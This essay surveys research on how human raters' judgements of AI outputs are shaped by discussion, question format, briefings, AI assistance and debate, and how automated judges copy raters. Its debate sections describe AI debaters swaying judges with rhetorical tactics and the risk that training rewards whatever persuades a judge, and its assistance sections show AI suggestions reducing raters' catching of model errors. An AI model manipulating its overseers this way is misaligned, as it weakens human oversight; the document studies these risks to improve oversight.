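In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing had 144 students estimate quantities such as crime figures over several rounds. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds and others did not. Those who did gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but as a group they were no more accurate. Lorenz and his colleagues could check accuracy because the questions had known factual answers. A developer asking raters a question of value would see only the growing agreement and confidence, and might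 mistake them for progress.

Raters should record a private verdict before they learn what anyone else thinks. The developer can then measure how discussion changes their verdicts.

#### When discussion makes views more extreme

When most members of a group lean the same way, discussion often pushes them further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarisation. Members hear more arguments for the view most of them already favour, and some want to be seen as firmly on the group's side.

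*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a study of about 60 people from the Colorado cities of Boulder, which is liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is conservative. Small groups, each drawn from one city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberal groups had generally become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, even in their anonymous individual answers. Opinions within each group also became more alike.

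A company that recruits all its raters in one region and has them discuss hard cases could get the same result. The raters would agree with each other more, and the company might report the discussion as a success, even though a group from another region could agree just as strongly on the opposite verdict.

#### Structured deliberation

Mixed groups, balanced information and trained moderators can reverse the pattern. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters from across the political spectrum to Texas for a long weekend of discussion called America in One Room. The participants read briefing papers with arguments on both sides, met in small moderated groups and questioned experts with opposing views. A comparison group of 844 people did not attend.

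*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), by Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, reports large changes in opinion on the issues that had most divided the parties. For example, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats also moved towards the middle on some of their party's more ambitious spending proposals.

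These figures show that people can change their minds about questions of value within days, and that discussion does not always make views more extreme. They are weaker evidence that the participants became less biased. The participants may have dropped mistaken beliefs about immigration, or adopted the outlook of the moderators and briefing papers. They may also have become reluctant to judge people like those sitting next to them harshly, perhaps out of greater sympathy or social pressure. Repeating the event with briefing papers by different writers would show how much the papers contributed.

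Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) studied much shorter discussions in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*. More than 3,000 people at a public event rated how acceptable the actions in several moral scenarios were, then discussed them in groups of three and tried to agree on a score. Groups often succeeded when the members with extreme views were unsure of them and another member was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates had the most influence on the group's verdict. They may have been good mediators, but a moderate score isn't more likely to be correct just because it is moderate, and a request might deserve a harm score of 95.

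Discussion within groups also reduces the number of independent judgements. Suppose 100 raters talk in groups of five, and their final scores have a correlation of 0.6 within each group. The formula for shared working conditions gives a divisor of 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 100 raters provide about as much information as 29 independent ones. This loss may be acceptable if discussion removes a serious bias. A developer can look for warning signs by assigning raters to groups at random and comparing the groups' verdicts. If each group reaches a firm consensus but the groups disagree, the verdict depends heavily on who was in each group.

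### Which procedures people accept

People who dislike a verdict may still accept it if they trust the procedure behind it. In 2022, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 people in the United States about seven ways of settling moral disagreements. The participants were recruited online and were not nationally representative. They said how much they agreed that a good social policy is one that comes from, for example, a representative body, a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree, or a long period of thought.

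Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked participants about the procedures as they stand, then about the same procedures in an imagined future society whose members are brilliant, well educated and determined to find the best solution. They also asked participants to suppose that this society's procedure had reached a conclusion opposite to their own, first in general and then on abortion.

On average, participants approved of democracy, maximising happiness, maximising consent, debate and long thought. They were closer to neutral about leaving matters to world-class experts or to friends and family. Approval rose for the ideal society and fell when the result went against the participant. Even on abortion, every procedure except leaving matters to friends and family drew more approval than disapproval.

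People tolerated these procedures but held the opinions themselves firmly. Most participants who did not think early abortion was immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds about a given moral belief in the next ten years. The voters in Texas changed their views much faster than that, so people may be poor at predicting how deliberation would affect their opinions.

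Some of the approval may have come from optimism. Most participants expected each procedure to move society somewhat closer to their own opinions, and those who expected this more strongly approved more. The correlations were all below 0.5, so optimism is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe also warn that people in surveys tend to agree with statements they read.

The survey measured whether people approve of these procedures, not whether the procedures lead to better decisions. It also described ideal thinkers, and developers cannot hire raters who meet that description. A follow-up, *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022), tried to weaken the result by using less favourable wording. Support fell when, for instance, the people making the decisions held moral or political beliefs opposed to the participant's own. Approval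 of a careful procedure therefore depends partly on who carries it out, so a developer that publishes its methods but not the make-up of its rater group may find it harder to persuade the public.

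## How questions and information are presented

After choosing good raters and giving them good conditions, a developer still has to decide how to present the question. This includes whether to ask for a score or a choice, which details to show, what background to supply, and whether an AI system may help. Each of these decisions can change a rater's verdict even when the rater's values stay the same.

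### Scores and comparisons

Developers can ask raters to score one output at a time, as PluriHarms did, or to choose between two. A choice shows only which output the rater prefers, even if the rater thinks both are excellent or both are dreadful. A system that decides when to refuse requests must estimate how harmful each request is, and comparisons alone are not enough for that.

Comparisons do avoid one problem with scores, which is that people use scales differently. Suppose a rater turns an opinion *v* into a score

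*s* = *a* + *kv*

where *a* is the rater's usual starting point and *k*, a positive number, is how widely the rater spreads scores out. The difference between the scores of two outputs is *k*(*v*₁ − *v*₂). The starting point has dropped out, and *k* changes the size of the difference but not which output comes first.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) shows how much scoring habits can vary. When raters judged aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of ratings, and another in 81%. Individual raters' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when based on comparisons, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when based on scores. Comparisons therefore produced more agreement, but neither format would remove a prejudice that all the raters shared.

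The two formats can also give different answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 for a language model's replies, and separately asked people to compare the same replies in pairs, with "equal" as an option. They then checked whether the reply with the higher score was also the one people chose. The two formats disagreed on about 59% of 500 pairs, but most of these mismatches were milder than the figure suggests:

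| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agreed, including ties | 40.6% |
| Scores tied, but the comparison had a winner | 27.5% |
| Scores had a winner, but the comparison tied | 17.5% |
| The formats had opposite winners | 14.2% |

Scores and comparisons picked opposite winners in about one pair in seven, or about a third of the pairs where both formats had a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, because the scores and comparisons seem to have come at least partly from different raters. In a separate check on comparisons alone, one rater's agreement with the majority of three others was only 63%, even with half credit when just one of the two judgements was a tie.

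The evaluation format also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and another on its comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 replies, then measured how often people preferred that reply to one from a reference model. When people compared replies, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored replies, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

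Some developers ask how strongly a rater prefers one option, which combines features of both formats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that people who compared the same two replies again chose the same one 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and fell to 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With only 75 repeats, that gap could be due to chance. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. On questions of value, this could remove cases where raters saw serious considerations on both sides.

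### Judging options together or apart

Showing options side by side can also make raters rely less on stereotypes. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Iris Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman (2016) had participants act as employers and choose candidates for a maths or word task. The employers saw each candidate's gender and score from an earlier round. Employers who considered one candidate at a time were influenced by stereotypes about which gender is better at the task. Those who saw two candidates together relied mainly on the scores, which are easier to interpret when there is another score to compare them with.

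A similar reversal can happen with moral judgements. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009), Neeru Paharia and colleagues described a company with a barely profitable cancer drug. In one version, the company raised the price from $3 to $9 a pill. In the other, it sold the drug to a smaller firm, which raised the price to $15. People who read only one version judged the company more harshly for raising the price itself, but people who read both thought the sale was worse. Seeing the two prices together probably drew attention to the patients, who paid more after the sale.

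A drawback of having raters judge replies side by side is that chatbot users nearly always see only one. Raters may think a reply with an extra warning is more responsible than the alternative, while a user who sees it alone may find it tiresome. Side-by-side judgement seems best when raters might otherwise rely on a stereotype or lack a standard to judge against, and separate judgement seems best when the developer wants to know how a user will experience the reply.

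### Order and wording

Even philosophers judged two moral cases differently depending on which came first, so a developer should expect order to affect raters too. When raters compare two replies, the usual remedy is to show each reply first to half of the raters. If appearing first helps every reply by the same amount, the advantage cancels out on average.

Wording is harder to balance because there may be no neutral version. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". A developer could use both and average the answers, but the average may not match what people would think on reflection. It might be better to show raters both descriptions together before they answer. Developers could identify the questions that need this by looking for inconsistent answers across wordings, like those found in PluriHarms.

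*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests stating risks as frequencies, such as 10 people in 100, which may reduce errors in reasoning about probability. It also suggests asking raters which option is better in light of a particular argument, instead of just asking which they prefer. Including an argument could make raters think harder, but it also gives whoever chooses the argument some influence over the answer.

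### The option not to answer

Some raters have no opinion on the question they are asked. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related on several issues. Ghafouri and colleagues use his work to argue that people often answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant, and note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the results.

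A forced choice can make raters who have no opinion appear to have a preference. Suppose 100 raters compare a plain reply with a polished one. Sixty have an opinion and split evenly. The other forty have none, but thirty of them pick the polished reply because it looks better. The polished reply wins 60 to 40 only because raters without an opinion had to choose.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) observes that few preference datasets let raters express indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. When Bansal and colleagues allowed ties, raters chose them in 31% of comparisons. The standard method of fitting a reward model to comparisons could not use these answers, so the researchers excluded ties when training theirs.

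Letting raters decline to choose also has drawbacks. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, found that "no opinion" options did not improve survey data and may have let people avoid the effort of thinking. In the aesthetic study, too, raters who called more ties agreed less with the group, which *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* takes as a sign that they were missing real differences. A developer could make declining less tempting by asking raters for a reason. The reasons also need to be recorded separately, because "the two are equally good", "I don't know enough" and "it depends who is asking" call for different responses, and a single "cannot say" button would not distinguish them.

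### Hiding irrelevant details

A developer can remove details that should not affect the verdict. The best-known evidence that this might help is an experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented CVs to American employers. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies than otherwise similar CVs with African American-sounding names.

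Removing names does not always help the people it is meant to protect. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon describe a French trial in which firms were randomly assigned to receive CVs with or without names. The firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the names were missing. The economists suggest that recruiters who could see that a candidate belonged to a minority had made allowances for weak points such as a gap in employment. The firms had also volunteered for the trial, so they may have been less prejudiced than most.

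*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that people were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when told its dialect. Without this information, some had apparently mistaken ordinary speech for abuse, and hiding everything about the tweet's author would not have corrected this mistake.

A developer therefore has to decide whether a detail is a source of prejudice or part of the context. An author's race, for example, might be both. The developer can test this by showing the detail to a random half of the raters, then asking people who know the community to explain any differences between the two groups' verdicts.

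### Supplying the facts

Raters often need more information. The longest debate about the effect of providing it concerns Justice Thurgood Marshall's claim in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972) that informed Americans would reject the death penalty. Researchers who test this "Marshall hypothesis" usually include his qualification, from the same opinion, that information would have little effect on people who support the penalty as retribution.

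Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar (1976) were the first to test the hypothesis, in *Public Opinion, the Death Penalty, and the Eighth Amendment*. They surveyed residents of Amherst, a college town in Massachusetts, and gave some of them essays on whether the death penalty works or on how it is carried out. Support fell among people who read about the penalty's effectiveness, though those who believed in retribution changed less. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe the study as confirming the hypothesis because this result fits it. But a drop in support in one town does not show that most Americans would reject the penalty.

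Later work raised doubts about how long the change lasts. The criminologist Robert Bohm measured students' opinions before and after his university courses on capital punishment, and found that support had fallen by the end. *Knowledge and Death Penalty Opinion* (Bohm, Vogel and Maisto, 1993) reports that two or three years later, students' opinions had returned almost to where they had started. The students may have forgotten the facts, or the teacher and classmates may have influenced them only while the course lasted. A developer who informs raters should therefore ask them again some weeks later.

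The choice of facts also affects people's answers. In *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty* (2001), Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke gave students different essays. An essay about innocent people sentenced to death reduced support for the death penalty more than one about deterrence. Both subjects are relevant, so a researcher with room for only one essay would have affected the result by choosing between them.

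Checking that every statement is true does not solve this problem. One briefing could accurately report the number of prisoners later found innocent, the cost of appeals and the lack of good evidence for deterrence. Another could accurately describe the murders, the wishes of victims' families and the killers who murdered again in prison. Choosing between them raises Firth's problem of deciding which facts are morally relevant. Someone who thinks only guilt and desert matter would leave out the cost of appeals, while someone who judges policies by their consequences would include it.

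Giving each side half of a briefing is fairer, but it assumes that there are two sides and that they deserve equal space. A developer can measure how much a briefing affects verdicts by randomly assigning raters to briefings written by people with opposing views. If the groups' verdicts differ, they depend on who wrote the briefing, which the raters did not choose.

Some gaps in knowledge are less controversial to fill. A rater who does not realise that a request would push a nuclear reactor beyond its safe limits needs to be told, and hardly anyone would call that a moral bias. Supplying facts is safest when people on every side of a question agree that the facts matter.

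### Confident and polished text

An output's tone can also affect how well raters spot its errors. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write replies that were more or less assertive. Raters tended to underestimate the number of factual errors in the assertive ones.

Bansal and colleagues found no clear difference in average length between the replies people preferred and those they rejected, but other studies have found that people favour longer answers. The effect of length may therefore depend on the task.

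Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the effect of style when an opponent had the chance to reply. Each of 369 participants read a written debate between two AI systems about a detective story, with one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used one of four tactics:

- putting a favourable piece of information early, so that it would colour what followed
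- arguing at greater length
- using logical fallacies
- using technical or legal jargon.

Across all tactics, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual tactics ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant. The longer arguments also contained an extra reason, so some of that shift may have been justified. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the result is less typical of ordinary text, though it resembles what could happen if training rewarded whatever persuades a judge.

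Only about 30% of participants correctly identified the side that was using a rhetorical tactic. Those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But they were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so some may simply have called the side they had rejected biased. The difference therefore doesn't establish that a warning about rhetoric would help.

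Developers cannot just remove all style from outputs before rating. When someone writes to a chatbot about a death in the family, a gentle tone is part of a good reply. It would be better to show raters two versions with the same content but different styles, and to ask about accuracy separately from tone.

### Help from an AI system

An AI assistant could check facts, point out flaws or suggest an answer. The danger is that raters over-rely on it, following it when it is wrong. Research on over-reliance has mostly used questions with answer keys.

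Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and the majority vote of human raters judged 80.6% correctly. They ran the system 50 times on each sentence and treated the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, people were right more often than the system (71.3% against 60.5%).

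Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged those 280 sentences and the system judged the rest. The researchers then tried ten forms of assistance. Showing people the system's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations from the evidence helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that people now judged roughly 85% of the difficult sentences correctly.

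As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them perform worse. A developer would therefore have to keep checking whether assistance still works, instead of testing it once on beginners.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied two kinds of AI help with 416 raters and 3,957 questions, including some about values and fairness. In one, Anthropic's model Sonnet gave raters up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason, without showing its confidence. In the other, a Gemini model divided the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

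The overall results hardly changed. Groups of three raters were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's divided tasks. These averages hide a large change in which questions people got right. Sonnet's own answers, given separately, were correct on 65.3% of the questions. On those, the raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with its suggestions. On the other 34.7%, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, a drop of 16.1 points. The effect on the total is

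0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points

so the gain and the loss nearly cancel. For someone using people to catch a model's errors, they are far from equal. The share of all questions on which raters would have corrected Sonnet fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Gemini's form of help produced a similar loss on the questions that Gemini had got wrong.

Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the values questions, when Sonnet's favourite answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 16% of the time, even though they could not see which answer was the favourite. On the fairness questions, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either form of help, so the effect varies a great deal by subject. The researchers also caution that these comparisons between conditions do not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

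An earlier experiment found a milder pattern, in which the model's suggestions helped people less when the model was wrong but did not clearly make them worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which the model's confidence was low. Showing people its top two answers improved their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance.

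Critiques are another option, since they point to a flaw and leave the verdict to the rater. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested this on computer code. People working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. A critic of a value judgement would have to decide what counts as a flaw, which is much more controversial than whether a program runs.

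Of these methods, showing raters evidence without a verdict has the best support. Asking for a first answer before showing any help would let a developer see what the help changed. With value judgements, however, someone has to choose which facts are relevant, which is also what made the death penalty briefings difficult. If an AI system searches for the facts, it also chooses which ones the rater will read.

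### Feedback about the rater's own values

An AI system could influence raters by telling them what kind of person they are, even without giving an opinion on the case. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Chan, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) tested this at Duke University with choices about donated kidneys. In each choice, one patient would live longer after the transplant and the other had more dependants. The researchers told participants that an AI system had analysed their values, but assigned the feedback at random.

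The experiment provides only weak evidence that fabricated AI feedback changes moral choices, although it is sometimes described as showing this. In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, received the feedback and made the same ten choices again. The feedback had no detectable effect, perhaps because people had already settled on a rule.

In the second study, 322 people received feedback about their priorities before making any choices. Those told they cared more about life expectancy chose the longer-lived patient 56% of the time, compared with 45% for people who received no feedback. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Telling people they cared more about dependants had no clear effect.

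The third study, with 369 people, compared an AI system with "expert psychologists" as the supposed source:

| Feedback that the person cares more about life expectancy | Choices for the longer-lived patient |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| From an AI system | 45% (*p* = 0.15) |
| From expert psychologists | 60% (*p* < 0.001) |

Only the feedback that supposedly came from psychologists had a clear effect, and feedback about dependants again had no effect. Chan and colleagues suggest that the word "expert" may have made the difference. People may also trust AI systems more now than they did in 2020, so the comparison is worth repeating. Until then, it is safer for developers to avoid telling raters what their values are, especially with an expert's authority, just before asking about them.

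### Letting two sides argue

In debate, each adviser to the rater faces an opponent who argues against it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, with each side learning to win the rater's verdict. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because the other side will expose a lie.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses a choice of holiday to show how a person who hears two AI systems argue can reach a better answer than they would have found alone. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point, but can follow both and judge which system has the better case.

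The same process could make a bad judge worse. A prejudiced judge who is willing to reconsider may change their mind when a debater exposes the prejudice. But a judge who enjoys having it confirmed will reward the debater who appeals to it, and the system will learn to do so more skilfully. This is why Irving and Askell expected debate to do harm when judges fall below some threshold of ability.

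Condorcet's jury theorem shows how this could work if the exchanges in a debate take the place of raters. Suppose the judge independently awards each of nine exchanges to the honest side with probability *q*, and the side that wins more exchanges wins the debate. A judge with *q* = 0.6 reaches the right verdict 73% of the time, and one with *q* = 0.4 only 27% of the time. Longer debates would widen this gap. *q* would vary with the question, so the same person could be above the threshold for medical ethics and below it for immigration. Irving and Askell also warned that the region between clear success and clear failure might be very large.

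Experiments with human judges have given mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that reading one argument for each side did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Two later studies used longer debates about stories that the judges could not read, though the debaters could show them quotations. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Julian Michael and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters, and judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

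*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, a subject people tend to have stronger feelings about than the plot of an unfamiliar story. Its participants were 34 people who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Each person gave a first answer, then questioned either two AI debaters or one AI adviser over three rounds. The single adviser again had a 50% chance of arguing for the truth.

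| Judges | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven points. The paper emphasises debate's 15-point advantage over a single adviser for mainstream judges, but about half of that gap arose because the adviser made their judgements worse. For sceptics, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when a single adviser contradicted it.

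Debate also left judges less overconfident. Their final confidence had a Brier score (a forecasting measure where lower is better) of 0.231 after hearing both sides debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Putting every claim at 50% would score 0.25, which is slightly worse than the judges did after debate but considerably better than they did after a single adviser.

The results of the detective debates were less encouraging: participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about six debates in ten, whichever side was telling the truth, and the judges did little better than chance overall. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues also chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the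 original story had found most suspicious. They had no comparison group that judged without a debate, so although the study shows that judges can do badly, it doesn't show that debate made them worse.

The contrast may be partly due to whether judges could check what they were told. In the studies by Michael and Khan, judges saw quotations that they knew came from the story, and in the study of COVID-19 claims, the debaters cited sources and answered questions. Readers of the detective debates could neither check quotations or sources nor ask questions. Irving and Askell also found questions useful in informal trials where two experts debated theoretical computer science. In one trial, a layperson judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar, and the honest expert never realised what had gone wrong. Letting the judge ask questions in the next debate fixed the problem.

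None of these experiments tests the threshold directly. Rahman and colleagues grouped judges by belief, not by ability, and the two groups began with similar accuracy. Researchers could test the hypothesis by measuring each person's judgement on one set of questions, holding debates on another, and checking whether the weakest judges lose accuracy while the strongest gain it.

All of these debates also had a correct answer. To get closer to values, Irving and Askell suggested returning to the CVs with different names. Two debaters would argue about whether to interview an applicant, and the researchers would vary only the name. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserves the interview, but most people would agree that the name should not decide it. If the name affected verdicts less after a debate than before, debate would have reduced a bias. The main difficulty is that the judges, unlike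 the employers in the original study, would know they were in an experiment.

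## Turning the judgements into an automated judge

An automated judge has to score cases that no rater has seen. To build one, a developer adjusts a model until its outputs match the raters' verdicts as closely as possible. The match is never exact, so the model reproduces some of the raters' errors and loses others. Decades before RLHF existed, psychologists worked out which errors survive, using models with only a few parameters.

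### Models that outperform the person they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings that Paul Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each read the results of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, for 861 psychiatric patients and rated how psychotic each patient seemed on an 11-step scale. The patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against it.

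For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the form

predicted rating = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*x*₁₁

where the *x*'s are a patient's 11 scores on the questionnaire and the *w*'s are weights. He chose the weights that brought the formula closest to that psychologist's own ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked both the psychologists and their formulas against the diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the truth and the formulas' ratings 0.31. The formula beat the person it copied in 86% of cases.

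The formulas did not need much data. When Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% of the formulas still beat their psychologist.

The explanation is that people apply their own rules unevenly. A psychologist who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. An equation from the psychology of judgement, known as the lens model equation, separates the two effects:

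*r*(person) = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*r*(formula) = *G* × *R*ₑ

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the truth, and *G* is how closely the person's formula resembles the best one. *R*ₛ is how well the person's formula predicts their own ratings, which *Determinants of linear judgment* interprets as how consistently the person applies their rule. *C* measures any valid insight that the formula misses, such as noticing that two scores have a special meaning in combination.

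For Goldberg's typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ 0.46, *R*ₛ 0.77 and *C* 0.08. The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist's own accuracy is 0.31 × 0.77, or about 0.24, plus about 0.05 for insight. The total of 0.29 is within rounding of the published 0.28. Inconsistency lowered the psychologist's accuracy by about 0.07, which is more than insight added.

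Averaging removes the same inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average scored 0.35 and a formula fitted to it scored 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the noise, so the formula could remove little more, and it still lost the psychologists' insight. The average also scored higher than the formula fitted to a typical individual psychologist. A developer who can afford many ratings of every case should therefore not expect a model to be more accurate than the raters' average, though a model costs less and can score new cases.

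#### Graduate admissions

Robyn Dawes reported a similar result in 1971 for applicants to the University of Oregon's psychology department. The faculty rated how well the admitted students were doing some years later. According to *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979), the admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, and a model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25.

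This is weaker evidence than Goldberg's. Dawes notes that only 23 of the 111 students could be used to assess the committee, because its rating scale had changed from year to year. With 23 students, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.24 to 0.56, so the difference between the committee and its model could easily be due to chance.

Dawes also asked whether the models succeeded because they captured people's expertise. He and Bernard Corrigan had built thousands of formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. They also tried equal weights. The table shows average correlations with the right answer.

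| Task | People | Models of the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

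Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from people, and equal weights did better in every row. Dawes says people are good at knowing which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. A developer could apply this to judgements of harm by asking raters how likely an injury is, how bad it would be and how many people it might affect, then combining the answers with a fixed rule.

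Weights matter more in moral conflicts than they did in these studies. Suppose one person counts consideration *Y* twice as much as *X*, and another does the reverse. If *X* and *Y* are measured on the same standardised scale and have a correlation of *ρ* across cases, the two people's totals have a correlation of

(4 + 5*ρ*) / (5 + 4*ρ*)

When the considerations are unrelated, the correlation between the two people's judgements is 0.8, so they mostly agree. It falls to zero when *ρ*, the correlation between the considerations, is −0.8. Hard moral cases often have this kind of negative correlation, because the option that is better in one respect is worse in another. In such cases, a model of a rater's values has to get the weights right.

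People can sometimes agree on a decision without agreeing on weights. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted a bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Dawes describes how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what mattered to them, then had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers more reliably than the existing one and caused less injury, and the city adopted it. This worked because one option was better than the existing bullet on every criterion, and many disputes over values have no such option.

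#### A later meta-analysis

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled studies that compared people with models of them. Psychologists call replacing a person with such a model "bootstrapping". The paper found no clear evidence that bootstrapping's success depended on the field or on whether the people were novices or experts. Bootstrapping worked better when researchers could check the answers against an objective outcome than when the standard was subjective. The studies that most favour bootstrapping are therefore the least similar to value judgements, which have no objective outcome.

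### Why the better rater can make the worse model

The most accurate psychologist in Goldberg's study did not produce the most accurate model. That person scored 0.39 and their model scored 0.42, while a colleague who scored 0.36 produced the best model, at 0.43. Larger differences are possible when raters differ in their mix of bias and noise.

Suppose, for illustration, that requests have correct harm scores. Rater A's scores have a bias of 10 points and noise with a standard deviation of 5. Rater B's have a bias of 4 and noise of 15. If the noise averages zero, the expected squared error of one judgement is

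mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A's is 100 + 25 = 125, and B's is 16 + 225 = 241. If each rater judges the same case several times independently, the noise term is divided by the number of judgements. A model fitted to very many judgements removes almost all of it.

| Mean squared error | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 125 | 241 |
| Average of three judgements of the same case | 108 | 91 |
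| Model fitted to very many judgements | 100 | 16 |

A developer who needs a person to decide one case should ask A, but a developer building an automated judge should use B, because B's model has less than a sixth of the error.

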